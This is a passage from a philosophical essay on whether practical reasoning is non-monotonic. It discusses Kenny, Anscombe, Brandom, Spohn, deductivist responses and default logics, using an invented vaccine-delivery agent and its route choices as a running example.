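Suppose the agent learns that it is raining and adds this fact to F, on the left of the entailment sign. Entailment is monotonic, so everything that followed before still follows and the plan is still satisfactory. The same is true of any new fact, even one that contradicts the agent's other premises, such as that the bridge is closed. Contradictory premises entail everything, so every plan then passes the test vacuously. The sensible response is to withdraw the means-end premise, but adding facts to F cannot do that.

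A new goal goes on the right. Suppose the van must also collect blood samples from a farm on the upstream road before it reaches the clinic. The bridge route achieves only the first goal. The upstream crossing achieves both, since the drive would get the van to the clinic by half past eleven, leaving half an hour for the farm stop before noon. The agent should now recommend the upstream crossing, although every fact it believed is still true, the first goal still stands, and the bridge would still get the vaccine there by noon.

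Kenny's system therefore consists entirely of ordinary deductions but is still non-monotonic as an account of practical inference. A goal is a premise of the practical argument but the conclusion of the deduction that tests the plan. Adding a goal makes that conclusion stronger, and premises that entail one statement need not entail a stronger one. In a note in *Validity and Practical Reasoning*, Mitchell (1990) makes the related observation that two actions may each be reasonable even though doing both would be unreasonable.

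New facts can also defeat a plan if the agent believes only that vans on the bridge route normally arrive by noon. This has little to do with action, since new facts can also defeat a bystander's guess about when the van will arrive. The non-monotonicity that comes from adding goals does belong to practical reasoning, because someone who is only making a prediction has no goals to add.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe rejected Kenny's logic, and Small sets out three of her reasons. One is that it "curiously and comically excludes" inferences to merely necessary means. If heating the hut is necessary but not sufficient to make it habitable, Kenny's rules don't support heating it. Another is that the rules let the reasoner add anything to a plan. If they support taking the bridge to get the vaccine there by noon, they also support taking the bridge and then driving the van into the river.

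Kenny's defenders could correctly answer that the agent also has the goal of keeping its van. But the designer would then have to list every goal that a plan might violate, and there is no more reason to expect that list to end than the list of things that can stop a van. Kenny's test establishes that a plan will secure the goals somebody has written down, but not that carrying out the plan is a good idea. In Anscombe's example, a man eats tripe for its vitamins. His reasoning may be faultless, but tripe is high in cholesterol, and he may be full, or a vegetarian, or about to eat somebody else's dinner.

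In Small's view, Anscombe's deepest objection to a special logic for practical reasoning was that it is superfluous. A gardener who wants spectacular plants may reason backward from that aim to putting certain substances in the soil. Someone who finds those substances in the soil may reason forward and predict that the plants will flourish. Both rely on the same conditionals. Small compares positing a special practical logic to claiming that the road from Thebes to Athens is different from the road from Athens to Thebes. If Anscombe is right, practical inference is one use of ordinary consequence, and there is no separate relation of practical consequence that could be monotonic or non-monotonic.

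### Brandom on material inference

In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, Robert Brandom (1998) doubts that a good inference must be a deductive argument with an unstated premise. He begins with "It is raining, so the streets will be wet". Those he calls formalists treat this as shorthand for an argument with the extra premise "if it is raining, the streets will be wet". Brandom thinks the inference is good as it stands, because of what its non-logical words mean. He calls such inferences materially good, and he takes the same view of "It is raining, so I shall open my umbrella".

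Followers of Donald Davidson would say that the second inference has a missing premise, "I want to stay dry", because it fails for somebody who wants to sing and dance in the rain like Gene Kelly. Brandom replies that this shows only that a contrary desire would defeat the inference. It would show that a desire to stay dry was a premise all along only if adding premises could never make a good inference bad, which is the point in dispute.

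He thinks everyday inferences do not stay good in this way. A dry, well-made match will light if I strike it. It won't light if it is also in a very strong electromagnetic field, but it will if a Faraday cage shields it from that field. If the room also has no oxygen, the shielded match won't light. Each added condition reverses the conclusion, and there is no obvious limit to how many could be added.

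Formalists usually handle exceptions by adding a *ceteris paribus* clause, as in "other things being equal, the match will light". Brandom accepts the phrase but denies that it abbreviates a set of further premises. The list of conditions to exclude would be infinite and, worse, indefinite, because nobody can say in advance what belongs on it. A general description doesn't help either. If "other things being equal" means "unless something interferes", the claim is only that the conclusion follows except where it doesn't. Brandom therefore treats the clause as "explicitly marking the nonmonotonicity of an inference", and adding it leaves the inference just as open to defeat.

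Brandom thinks that "should" and "ought" similarly put into words a pattern of reasoning that people already accept. The agent's linking premise is that the van should take the bridge route if the vaccine must be there by noon and the bridge will get it there. On this view, the premise describes an inference that was already good without it. In the version in his book *Articulating Reasons*, Brandom also suggests that attempts to make rational choice theory the general theory of reasons for action rest on a mistaken philosophy of logic.

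His reply to the Davidsonians works as a defence, because finding something that would spoil an argument doesn't prove that a premise is missing. But he has not proved that nothing is missing either, and he says so. He claims only that one need not talk as the formalist does, not that one cannot. He prefers his own way on the grounds that it explains more. We can define a formally valid inference as a materially good one that stays good however we replace its non-logical words, but he sees no way to define material goodness in terms of formal validity. He may well be right about which notion is more basic, but that gives the designer of a delivery agent no reason to leave the premise out.

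Schaefer (2016), in *Brandom's Account of Reasoning*, accepts that everyday reasoning is non-monotonic but argues that Brandom's theory cannot account for an important part of it. In his example, a man believes that there are potatoes in the house because he and his wife bought some recently. He sees the empty potato basket and changes his mind. Then his wife says that she moved the potatoes somewhere cooler, and he again believes that there are potatoes in the house. Schaefer calls this entitlement recovery, and it resembles the reinstatement in Pollock's example of the swans. Schaefer argues that the three kinds of inferential relation from which Brandom builds his theory of language let a person lose a conclusion but never regain it.

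A delivery agent with that defect would give up the bridge when it heard about a flood and could not return to it when the water went down. So a consequence relation needs to be more than non-monotonic. Schaefer also improves on Brandom's case against listing exceptions in advance. Whether the electromagnetic field is an exception depends on whether there is a Faraday cage, and whether the cage helps depends on whether there is oxygen. To rule out defeaters one at a time, a reasoner would have to know, for each one, what else was true.

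### Asarnow's four considerations

Asarnow defines defeasibility without mentioning logical consequence. A set of norms for reasoning is defeasible if it endorses drawing a conclusion from some set of attitudes but not from some larger set. He offers four reasons to think the norms of practical reasoning are defeasible. Deductivists, who think practical arguments can be deductively valid, have a response to each.

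The simplest argument that practical inference is non-monotonic is an analogy. Reasoning about facts is often defeasible, so it would be strange if reasoning about action were not, especially as practical reasoning may include reasoning about facts. The deductivist can accept this. The delivery agent infers defeasibly from the map feed that the bridge is open, but it may then deduce its recommendation from its goal, its means-end premise and its linking premise. On Asarnow's definition, a single defeasible norm makes the whole set of norms defeasible, so his conclusion could be true even if every step from goal and means to recommendation were deductive.

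Asarnow also appeals to undercutting, which epistemologists take as a sign that the support it removes was defeasible. He thinks that some practical reasons undercut others in the same way, as when a moral prohibition silences a desire. The deductivist's best reply is that the original reason was badly stated. The premise should say that the person wants to do something *permissible*, and the prohibition makes that premise false. This reply is more convincing than a similar one about lighting a match would be, because nobody can list everything that might stop a match from lighting, while the single word "permissible" covers every prohibition. The reply is much less help to an agent that has to find out what is permissible.

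His third consideration concerns a version of the emperor Caligula, who wants pleasure and correctly believes that harming innocent people will bring him some. Asarnow assumes that the norms of practical reasoning endorse the step from these attitudes to an intention to harm the innocent. But if Caligula also believes that harming them is wrong, the same step would make him akratic, meaning that he would be acting against his own judgement. Knowingly bringing that about is not good reasoning. With the added belief, his attitudes no longer support the intention, so the norms are defeasible.

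A deductivist can reply with Harman's point that modus ponens is valid even though someone who believes *p* and *if p then q* but thinks that *q* is false should not infer *q*. The comparison isn't perfect, because those three beliefs are inconsistent, whereas Caligula could consistently want pleasure, know how to get it and think the means wrong. To make the cases match, the deductivist has to give Caligula a linking premise, such as that he ought to do whatever will bring him pleasure. That premise conflicts with his belief that harming the innocent is wrong, and he should give the premise up. The reply therefore succeeds only for people who already think that practical arguments need linking premises.

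Asarnow's last point is that defeasibility explains why the customer has no reason to drink gasoline in order to look sophisticated. He acknowledges that this will not persuade those who explain the case differently. A deductivist, for example, can say that the customer should drink it only if nothing more important is at stake, and that this further premise is false.

Asarnow doesn't have a conclusive argument and doesn't claim to. He makes a good case that a person who reasons well will sometimes learn more and then decline to form an intention that was reasonable before, but the deductivist doesn't deny this.

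### Whether practical arguments can be valid

*On Normative Practical Reasoning* (Spielthenner 2013) proposes a test that gives a very different result. It counts a piece of practical reasoning as valid if and only if the premises are inconsistent with the denial of the conclusion. The premises and conclusion may be desires or other attitudes as well as beliefs, so the inconsistency may be an incoherence among attitudes. Spielthenner does not define this incoherence precisely, but he has in mind one "of the same nature as logical inconsistency". If adding attitudes cannot make an incoherent set coherent, just as adding statements cannot make an inconsistent set consistent, then valid practical reasoning is monotonic.

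This is hard to reconcile with Spielthenner's treatment of the flight to Paris, where a conclusion that followed validly no longer follows after the news about KLM. His earlier paper contains most of a solution. Its proofs start from a fixed set of *all* the alternatives open to the agent, and an act is practically necessary if it is better than every other member of the set. Learning about KLM changes the set, so the traveller has replaced one of his starting points, not just added to them. The proofs are ordinary deductions, and the defeasibility comes from the assumption that the set was complete.

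Spielthenner also warns in the 2013 paper that a conclusion containing "ought" may not be practical. Someone who believes that Catholics are obliged to go to church on Sundays, and that today is Sunday, may infer that Catholics ought to go to church today. This is valid if the conclusion reports what the rules of the Church require. It is not valid if the conclusion is a desire that Catholics go, because a person could consistently believe all of this and have no such desire. Spielthenner thinks that people confuse the two because they use the same sentence for both. People could confuse the two in the same way when the delivery agent concludes that "the van should take the bridge". The dispatcher may accept this as a correct report of what company policy implies and still not want to send the van.

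Mitchell argues against the claim, which he associates chiefly with Kenny, that practical reasoning has a kind of validity that theoretical reasoning cannot have. He reconstructs its appeal as follows. An intention is reasonable, roughly, if a person could arrive at it by reasoning well about what to do. Reasoning well about what to do seems to be a different kind of achievement from reasoning well about what is the case. One might then conclude that the two differ in what makes the reasoning valid. This last step is doubtful, because if Anscombe is right, they differ in what the reasoning is for.

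In his 2008 paper, Spielthenner lists Mitchell among the writers who deny that practical arguments can be logically conclusive, and gives two main grounds for that view. The first is that the conclusion of a practical argument is neither true nor false, so the usual definition of validity does not apply. The second is Hume's law, the principle that no "ought" follows from purely factual premises. The argument about the van can meet the second objection, since its goal and its linking premise already contain "must" and "should". The first objection is stronger, although it applies more clearly to an action or an intention than to a statement about what the van should do.

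### Spohn's ranks

In *Defeasible normative reasoning*, Wolfgang Spohn (2019) sets out to explain how the practical syllogism can be defeasible. He distinguishes two senses of "ought". A purely normative ought, such as the requirement that patients get their vaccine on time, does not depend on the facts, while a fact-regarding ought, such as the recommendation to take the bridge, does. He compares the first to the value something has in itself and the second to the value it has for what it brings about.

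Spohn represents both with ranking functions, which he originally developed to describe belief. An epistemic ranking function gives each possible situation a number that says how firmly the agent disbelieves it, with 0 for situations that it doesn't disbelieve at all. A normative ranking function similarly grades situations by how objectionable they are. Spohn's main proposal is that the fact-regarding ranks are the sum of the two. Here is a small example for the van, with invented numbers:

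| Route | Bridge | Epistemic rank | Normative rank | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | open | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge | closed | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Upstream | open | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Upstream | closed | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The long drive upstream is a slight drawback (1) and a late vaccine is a serious one (3). In ranking theory, a group of situations takes the rank of its lowest-ranked member. Taking the bridge therefore has rank 0 and going upstream has rank 1, so the van should take the bridge. If the agent learns that the bridge is closed, only the second and fourth rows remain. The bridge now has rank 5 and the upstream crossing rank 3, so the recommendation changes to going upstream, even though the numbers in the table are the same.

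This account is more informative than just calling the inference defeasible, because it shows how much each belief and norm contributes. It also covers a long series of revisions, which Brandom's theory apparently can't. If the agent later learns that the report of the closure was a hoax, it can go back to the first and third rows.

In this simple form, however, the method handles ignorance badly. Suppose the map feed goes stale and the agent has no idea whether the bridge is open, so all the epistemic ranks are 0. A careful dispatcher would at least phone to check, but the method still selects the bridge because its lowest sum is still 0. That sum comes from the more favourable case, so the serious harm in the other case has no effect on the choice.

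In ordinary logic, "if nobody heats the hut, it will not be habitable" is equivalent to "if the hut is habitable, somebody has heated it", and reasoning to a necessary means relies on the second form. Spohn points out that defeasible conditionals don't reverse in this way. Suppose that of a hundred vans, ninety-five avoid the bridge and ten of those arrive on time, while five take the bridge and four of those arrive on time. Vans that avoid the bridge are normally late, but most of the vans that arrive on time have still avoided it. Somebody who knows only that doing without a means normally leads to failure therefore can't use the deductive argument from necessary means.

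### Actions, intentions and "ought" judgements

Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what the conclusion of a practical argument is. Anscombe, like Aristotle, thought it is an action. Broome thinks it is an intention, Searle a decision, and others an imperative, a desire or a judgement about what ought to be done. Spohn sets Aristotle's view aside because he wants to treat the practical syllogism as an inference between sentences.

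If the conclusion of a practical inference is an action, we can't apply the definition of monotonicity until we specify how the premises are supposed to relate to that action. On Small's reading of Anscombe's early view, the premises show what is good about the action. Further information about the tripe can undermine this, so practical reasoning is defeasible on that reading. If the relation is Kenny's, new goals can undermine it but new facts cannot. These answers are compatible because they concern different relations.

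Broome and Asarnow both take the conclusion of practical inference to be an intention, but they still seem to disagree. Broome asks whether the contents of the attitudes form a valid inference. When the reasoning is about necessary means, they do, whatever else the person believes. Asarnow asks whether it would be good reasoning to form the intention, and the answer can change as the person learns more. A deductivist can give both answers about the same person at the same time, so the disagreement is mostly about words.

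There is more to dispute when the conclusion is a statement about what the van should do. Ordinary deduction applies to such statements, and the argument for the bridge is valid once it includes the linking premise. The blood samples from the farm show that this premise was too simple, since the goal still stands and the bridge would still achieve it, but the van should go upstream. It is a substantive question whether anyone can write a linking premise that still holds whatever further goals are added, or whether all such premises have exceptions that nobody can list.

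A similar question arises about the means-end premise, but here we should separate the general claim from the particular one. Brandom's match is a good reason to doubt any general claim that vans on the bridge route always arrive by noon. The agent's premise is only that the vaccine will be there by noon if *this* van sets out *now*. That premise needs no list of exceptions to be true. Once the van sets out, the premise turns out true if the vaccine arrives in time and false if the van meets a barrier. At ten o'clock, though, the agent cannot deduce the premise from anything else it knows.

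## Moving the exceptions into explicit premises

The delivery agent cannot deduce its means-end premise from anything else it knows, and people who want to keep ordinary deduction accept this. They hold that logic covers what follows from the premise, not how the agent came to believe it. Their case goes like this:

1. Deductive consequence is monotonic, so news cannot make a valid argument invalid.
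2. News can give the agent a reason to stop believing one of the premises.
3. An argument supports its conclusion only for somebody who believes the premises.
4. So news can lead an agent to withdraw a recommendation even if every inference it makes is monotonic.

Ferguson argues for the first half of this in *Monotonicity in Practical Reasoning*. He points out that monotonicity belongs to the form of a deductive argument, not to its content, which is what the premises and conclusion claim. A flood can make the content false without changing the form. He also complains that default logics, which use special rules with built-in exceptions, fail to preserve other intuitions about everyday reasoning that matter as much as defeasibility.

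Ferguson also proposes a monotonic argument form for generalisations that have exceptions. Oaksford and Hahn object that it yields tautologies of the "either this or that" kind, and that he needs a procedural "hack" to favour one half. A dispatcher learns nothing useful from being told that the vaccine will either arrive by noon or not. Zenker (2006), in *Monotonicity and reasoning with exceptions*, also rejects the form as a general solution. He finds that its conclusion is one-sided and not itself open to defeat, and that in one example it is wrong. These look like serious problems for Ferguson's form, but the four steps above don't use it and need only ordinary validity.

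### What entailment leaves to the agent

The second step comes mainly from Israel. *Real Rules of Inference* (Loui, 1986) quotes a passage in which he denies, as Harman later did, that modus ponens tells people what to believe. He thinks it would be "one lousy policy" if treated as a rule for belief. He advised researchers in artificial intelligence to look for the real rules of inference in epistemology and the philosophy of science.

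Harman adds that principles for revising beliefs, unlike logical principles, have exceptions, and that even "avoid inconsistency" has them. Someone who finds a contradiction in their beliefs but has no time to work out the best repair may do better to tolerate it and keep it isolated. *Notes on Practical Reasoning* (Harman, 2011) extends the distinction to plans. If Mary intends to meet Bob at his house and learns that he won't be there, she should change her plans, but no rule of formal logic requires her to. Harman also says that practical reasoning often requires an arbitrary choice. Mary may pick any one of several equally good routes, but Bob, who knows only that the routes are equally good, should not believe that she took a particular one.

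This helps the deductivist less than it may seem to. If the principles for revising beliefs have exceptions, an agent that revises its beliefs still needs principles with exceptions, whatever logic it then uses to reason from the revised beliefs.

Loui took Israel's advice and looked to the philosophy of science. He describes statements that an agent treats as infallible but corrigible. The agent reasons from them without attaching a probability, but may later revoke their special status. The means-end premise is a good example. Representing this status as a probability of one would be a mistake, because standard updating on evidence can never lower that probability. An agent that gave its means-end premise a probability of one could not become less confident in it after a report of a flood.

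An acceptance rule determines which statements get this status. The simplest accepts a statement *h* if it is probable enough on the agent's total evidence K:

Accept *h* if and only if Prob(*h* | K) > 1 − ε, for some small ε.

More evidence can lower this probability, so the rule may accept the means-end premise and later reject it. Loui observes that we can find which non-monotonic inferences survive by comparing what the rule accepts before and after we add evidence.

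Morgan (2000), in *The Nature of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, makes the boldest case for deduction. In his example, his friend Sarah wants to shop without crowds. It is ten on a Wednesday morning, so she concludes that the mall will be quiet. When she remembers that it is discount day for pensioners, she concludes that it will be crowded. She then remembers that the health department has warned pensioners about flu, and changes her mind again. She has not rejected any premise she stated. According to Morgan, each new fact makes her change her mental model of the mall, and she then applies standard logic to the new model. The principles that guide these changes contain empirical assumptions, such as how careful pensioners are, and Morgan thinks we should test them like any other scientific generalisation.

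He also claims to prove that a rational non-monotonic logic is impossible. He treats a set of statements as a theory that a person accepts as a whole, since it would be bizarre to believe thermodynamics but not its second law. On this view, a theory is never more acceptable than any part of it. Suppose that, for every rational believer, a conclusion is at least as acceptable as its premises taken together. Adding a premise cannot make the premises more acceptable as a whole, so the conclusion is still at least as acceptable as they are. The relation between premises and conclusion is therefore monotonic.

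A defender of non-monotonic logic can accept this but reply that it concerns a different relation from the one Sarah is interested in. She wants to know how likely a crowd is given what she knows, and that likelihood can go up or down as she learns more. Morgan's account of how she changes her mind is much more persuasive than his claim that no other account could be rational.

### Listing the exceptions

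The deductivist still has to write the premises down. One way is to list everything that could go wrong:

- If the van sets out by the bridge route now, the bridge is open, the road is clear and the battery is sound, the vaccine will be at the clinic by noon.
- The bridge is open, the road is clear and the battery is sound.

These entail the means-end premise. But ice or a strike would make the conditional false, and Brandom gives reasons to think that the list of such exceptions is indefinite as well as long.

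Even with a finite list of conditions, the agent can deduce a conclusion that it would have refused to accept directly. Suppose the list has twenty independent conditions, each with a probability of 0.99, and the agent accepts anything more probable than 0.95. It accepts all twenty and can deduce from them that the vaccine will arrive. But the probability that they all hold is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, which is below its threshold. Harman makes the general point that when many premises together imply a conclusion, the conclusion can be much less probable than any of them.

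Loui connects this problem with the lottery paradox. In a large enough fair lottery, a reasoner who follows the threshold rule accepts, for each ticket, that it will lose, and also accepts that one ticket will win. Under Keith Lehrer's rule, a reasoner accepts a statement only if it is more probable than each of its competitors, and so accepts nothing about individual tickets. Henry Kyburg keeps the threshold but gives up the principle that a reasoner may join any accepted statements into one. In his system, joining a few statements is usually safe, but it becomes less safe as the number grows. A deductivist who adopted Kyburg's remedy could accept all twenty conditions about the van and still decline to conclude that the vaccine will arrive, but would give up a good deal of ordinary deduction.

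The risk exists with or without the list. An agent that writes "the bridge route will get the vaccine there by noon" as a single premise runs the same eighteen per cent risk, but has no figures to multiply to estimate it.

Default rules don't avoid the paradox either. Harman thinks that rational people ought to believe that at least one of their beliefs is false, which makes their beliefs jointly inconsistent. Perlis, developing an idea of Israel's, argues that default reasoning also leads to inconsistent beliefs if it has certain properties we would want, and that any theory of commonsense reasoning has to deal with inconsistency.

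### Adding a completeness premise

The agent can add a premise that the list is complete instead of lengthening it. The philosopher Richard Holton proposed something like this for moral principles. He allows a moral argument to include the clause "That's it", which means roughly that nothing outside the argument bears on the verdict. Together with a suitable principle, "this would be a killing" and "That's it" imply that the act would be wrong. If the killing would be in self-defence, the clause is false, so we can keep the principle.

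The van's argument might go as follows:

- If the van sets out by the bridge route now and no exception holds, the vaccine will be at the clinic by noon.
- The bridge is not closed, the road is not blocked and the battery is not flat.
- No exception holds beyond those three.

When the agent hears about ice, it drops the third premise. On Holton's version, the clause refers to whatever argument it appears in, so adding the ice to the premises changes what the clause means. The longer argument therefore replaces one of the original premises with a different claim in the same words. Monotonicity applies only when all the original premises are kept, so it doesn't apply here.

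Exceptions are hard to define. If an exception is anything that would stop the vaccine from arriving on time, the conditional is a truism, and the second and third premises together amount to a prediction that the plan will work. The agent would then be assuming what it wanted to find out. This is close to Oaksford and Hahn's complaint that Ferguson makes everyday inferences sound by definition. If the designer defined exceptions more narrowly, say as obstacles on the road and faults in the van, an inspector could investigate the completeness premise, but the conditional would be false on a morning when the driver fell ill. The designer has to decide how to divide the risk of error between the conditional and the completeness premise, and no definition removes it from both.

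A completeness premise can also be about the agent's information instead of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on defeasible reasoning discusses Hector Levesque's formal system, which has an operator meaning "all I know". An agent that knows only that the van is at the depot and that the feed shows the bridge open can infer that it knows of no ice. After it learns about the ice, it has to replace its old statement of all it knows, which is now false.

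The advantage is that the agent can usually establish such a premise by searching its own files. But the premise does not entail that the road is free of ice. To conclude that, the agent also needs to believe that it would have heard about any ice. A similar belief about floods was false on the morning the bridge closed and nobody told the agent.

### Making the judgement relative to evidence

Perhaps the agent should claim only that its evidence favours the bridge, not that the vaccine will arrive. Donald Davidson's 1970 essay on weakness of will treats prima facie practical judgements this way, comparing them to judgements of probability. A falling barometer makes rain likely, and a red sky at night makes it unlikely. Both signs may appear on the same evening, so somebody who knows of only one should not be very confident about whether it will rain.

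Here are some invented chances of getting the vaccine to the clinic by noon, on the assumption that nothing else matters.

| The agent's evidence | Bridge | Upstream crossing | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it knows at ten (E) | 0.95 | 0.80 | bridge |
| E and a report of ice on the bridge | 0.60 | 0.80 | upstream crossing |

After the report, the bridge is still the better route relative to E. The agent has no reason to withdraw that judgement, which is compatible with the new one. But the judgement no longer supports taking the bridge, because the agent now has evidence beyond E. In that respect it resembles the good but indecisive arguments that Kock finds in public debate.

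The agent therefore needs a rule about which evidence to act on. Davidson's was to do what seems best on all the available relevant reasons, and he modelled it on the requirement, familiar from theories of induction, to use one's total evidence. The recommendation then has a valid argument:

- E is all the relevant evidence the agent has.
- Relative to E, the bridge gives the best chance of arriving by noon.
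- The van should take whichever route gives the best chance relative to all the relevant evidence the agent has.
- So the van should take the bridge.

News of the ice makes the first premise false and does not affect the others. The first premise is again a completeness premise like Levesque's. The calculations are ordinary mathematics, and the argument is monotonic. But the rule of total evidence selects the bridge given E and the upstream crossing given a larger body of evidence that includes E, so in this version the rule is what is non-monotonic.

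This version avoids the lottery paradox because the agent never has to turn a high probability into outright belief. Loui describes a simple Bayesian agent of this kind, which adds to its evidence only what it observes. He thinks such an agent should not treat a scientific theory or an empirical generalisation as fully accepted. The van's agent would have to assign a probability to everything it had not observed, including the claim that bridges hold up vans.

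Another drawback matters more for the choice between the two approaches. One attraction of explicit premises was that a bad recommendation would always trace back to a false premise. On the morning of the unreported flood, however, all three evidence-relative premises are true. E is all the relevant evidence the agent has, the bridge gives the best chance relative to E, and we may suppose that the rule is correct. The argument is sound, and the van still drives to a closed bridge. A deductivist can say that the recommendation was right and the agent was unlucky. That seems reasonable, but the fault lies in the map feed, or in whoever failed to report the flood, rather than in the premises.

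### From a default rule to an assumption

The relation between the two approaches is easier to see in symbols. Let G be the goal, M the means-end premise and T the conclusion that the van should take the bridge route. The default rule is that from G and M the agent may infer T unless it has information to the contrary. To turn this into a strict rule, which is an ordinary conditional, we add an assumption N, "nothing is abnormal":

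G ∧ M ∧ N → T

The agent also needs instructions for when to assume that N holds. In David Poole's Theorist, a reasoning system from the 1980s, the designer divides statements into facts, which the system always keeps, and hypotheses, which it may assume as long as they are consistent with the facts. The system then uses only classical deduction. In our example, G, M and the strict rule are facts, and N is a hypothesis.

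Suppose the bridge authority forbids the load. G and M remain true, but the ban entails ¬N because the designer has included the fact that such a ban is abnormal.

| Stage | Default rule | Strict rule with N |
|---|---|---|
| Ten o'clock | Nothing blocks the rule, so the agent infers T | N is consistent with the facts, so the agent assumes it and deduces T |
| The ban arrives | The ban blocks the rule | The facts now entail ¬N, so the agent cannot assume N |
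| Result | T has lost its support | T has lost its support |
| The agent learns that the ban was a hoax and deletes it | The rule applies again and the agent infers T | The agent can assume N again and deduces T |

The recommendations are the same at every stage. Deducing T from G, M, N and the strict rule is monotonic, but the agent can assume fewer hypotheses as facts are added, so Theorist as a whole is non-monotonic.

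Assumption-based argumentation works in much the same way. Each assumption has a contrary, and the only way to attack an argument is to argue for the contrary of one of its assumptions. An argument from the ban to the contrary of N therefore defeats the recommendation. In *Non-Monotonic Inference Properties for Assumption-Based Argumentation*, Čyras and Toni treat this as non-monotonic inference and examine how far it satisfies cautious monotony, the principle that learning something you already expected should not overturn a conclusion. They need three formulations of the principle, which they test under several ways of deciding which arguments to accept. Translations of this sort are fairly common. Straßer shows how to translate between the three main families of non-monotonic logic, one of which is formal argumentation.

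The translation also changes the type of attack. A report that undercut the default rule now undermines the premise N instead. In ASPIC+, the designer's ranking can block an undermining attack but not an undercutting one, so an agent whose designer ranks N highly could ignore a weak report that would have stopped it before. To keep the recommendations the same, the designer has to rank N no higher than any report that ought to defeat it.

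### Running the rule backwards

The agent can also use its strict rule in reverse, because a conditional of classical logic is equivalent to its contrapositive. In this case we get:

G ∧ M ∧ ¬T → ¬N

Suppose the dispatcher says that the van should not take the bridge, but doesn't give a reason. If the agent trusts the dispatcher and still believes G and M, it can deduce that something is abnormal and ask what it is. If its recommendations for two other vans also depend on N, it can hold them back while it waits for an answer.

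Most default rules don't support this inference. Crupi, Dalmonte and Iacona (2024), in *Non-Monotonicity and Contraposition*, give two reasons why theorists have usually left contraposition out of non-monotonic logic. One is that it seems to have counterexamples. Birds typically fly, but it sounds odd to say that things that don't fly are typically not birds. The other is a short proof that contraposition brings monotonicity back if we also keep right weakening, the principle that whatever supports a claim also supports anything of the form "that claim or something else". Write S for "the van sets out by the bridge route", A for "the vaccine arrives by noon", C for "the bridge is closed" and |~ for "defeasibly supports":

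1. S |~ A (the default).
2. ¬A |~ ¬S (contraposition).
3. ¬A |~ ¬S ∨ ¬C (right weakening).
4. S ∧ C |~ A (contraposition again).

According to the last line, setting out for a closed bridge supports arriving on time. The same steps would work for any C, so nothing could defeat the default.

Crupi and colleagues give up right weakening, so a reason for a claim need not be a reason for a weaker claim, but they keep contraposition. They note that "Sophie is French, therefore she can read French" seems no more compelling than "Sophie cannot read French, therefore she is not French", though neither is conclusive. They trace the disagreement to Rudolf Carnap's distinction between how well supported a statement is given the evidence and how much the evidence adds to that support.

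Carnap's distinction helps with Spohn's point that defeasible conditionals do not reverse. In the earlier example, four of the five vans that take the bridge are punctual, and so are ten of the ninety-five that avoid it. Most punctual vans have therefore avoided the bridge, but the inference does reverse if we consider increases in support. Avoiding the bridge raises the chance of being late from 86 to about 89 per cent, and being on time raises the chance that a van took the bridge from 5 to about 29 per cent. Punctuality is therefore evidence that a van used the bridge, though not enough to justify believing it. An agent can use increases in support to find clues to follow up, but it should require enough support for belief when it wants a conclusion to act on.

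The strict rule with N keeps both contraposition and right weakening, and the proof is not a problem for it. The rule entails that the vaccine will arrive if the van sets out, the bridge is closed and nothing is abnormal, but these three conditions never hold together because a closed bridge is abnormal.

Contraposition can mislead the agent in other ways, however. When the dispatcher rules out the bridge, the strict rule implies only that G, M or N is false. An agent that kept assuming N would conclude that the bridge could not get the vaccine there or that the clinic no longer wanted it, when the dispatcher may have promised the bridge to somebody else. For cases like this, Poole let designers add constraints to Theorist that stop it from using a hypothesis in unwanted directions. The problem need not arise in assumption-based argumentation, because its rules run only from premises to conclusion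 unless the designer also writes the reverse. So the ability to reason backwards comes from using a classical conditional, and an agent can have an explicit N without that ability.

### An assumption with a name

With an explicit N, the agent can attach a list of assumptions to each conclusion. The list for "the van should take the bridge" contains N, and the list for "forty minutes after ten is 10:40" is empty. Nutter, in *What Else Is Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logics?*, complains that non-monotonic systems lose this distinction between fully justified inferences and reasonable presumptions. A system does lose it if it stores T among its beliefs without recording how it derived T. But ASPIC+ names its default rules, and each argument includes the rules used to build it, so a designer can keep the distinction without turning defaults into premises.

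Naming a premise helps little if nobody knows how to check it. A dispatcher told to confirm that "nothing is abnormal" wouldn't know what to check. The designer can split N into more specific parts, such as "the map feed is current", "the bridge will bear the load" and "nothing else is abnormal". A phone call could settle whether the feed is current, and the bridge authority publishes weight limits. The agent could also assign each part to a different person. No particular check will settle the last part, because it covers everything the designer didn't think of.

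### Why the agent believes N

The main objection to the deductive approach is that the agent believes the last part, that nothing else is abnormal, only because it looked and found nothing. Programmers call the general method negation as failure, in which a program treats a statement as false because it could not prove it. But the inference from "no exception found" to "no exception" is clearly defeasible. If the agent learns of an exception, it has to withdraw the conclusion, even though it is still true that it had found none at ten. So the designer has only moved the default rule from the argument for T to the argument for N.

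The deductivist can concede all of this. Israel and Harman never claimed that people acquire their premises by deduction. The deductivist claims that the defeasible step should happen in one place, where somebody can examine it, and that the rest of the argument can then be ordinary logic.

If Morgan is right that principles for adopting assumptions are empirical, we can also ask how reliable this one is. Bayesian probability, which Oaksford and Hahn mention as another possible response to defeasibility, helps answer that. Suppose that something abnormal happens on one morning in ten, that the agent's search finds it four times out of five, and that the search never raises a false alarm. Out of a thousand mornings, a hundred are abnormal and the search misses twenty of them. The agent therefore finds nothing on 920 mornings, and N is true on 900 of these, or about 98 per cent. If the map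 feed has failed and the search can't find anything, the agent finds nothing on all thousand mornings, and N is true on only 90 per cent of them. In both cases the agent's reason for believing N is that it found no exception, but it is more than four times as likely to be wrong when the feed has failed.

These figures would be just as informative about a default rule, because an agent using one also relies on having found no exception. The deductivist's reply therefore doesn't show that inferring N is safer than using the default it replaced. At most, it shows that a designer who has written N down is more likely to ask how the agent searched for exceptions. The figures also depend on how often past mornings were abnormal, so they are of little use in predicting a kind of trouble that has never happened before.

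## Default rules for actions whose exceptions cannot be listed

An agent can assume that nothing will go wrong on the bridge route, but it cannot instead list everything that could, because the list has no end. John McCarthy met this difficulty, known as the qualification problem, when he tried to write down common-sense knowledge for a program he had proposed in 1960, which would choose its actions by deducing that it should perform them. *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right fit for each other. Adding more conditions soon makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of one that is missing.

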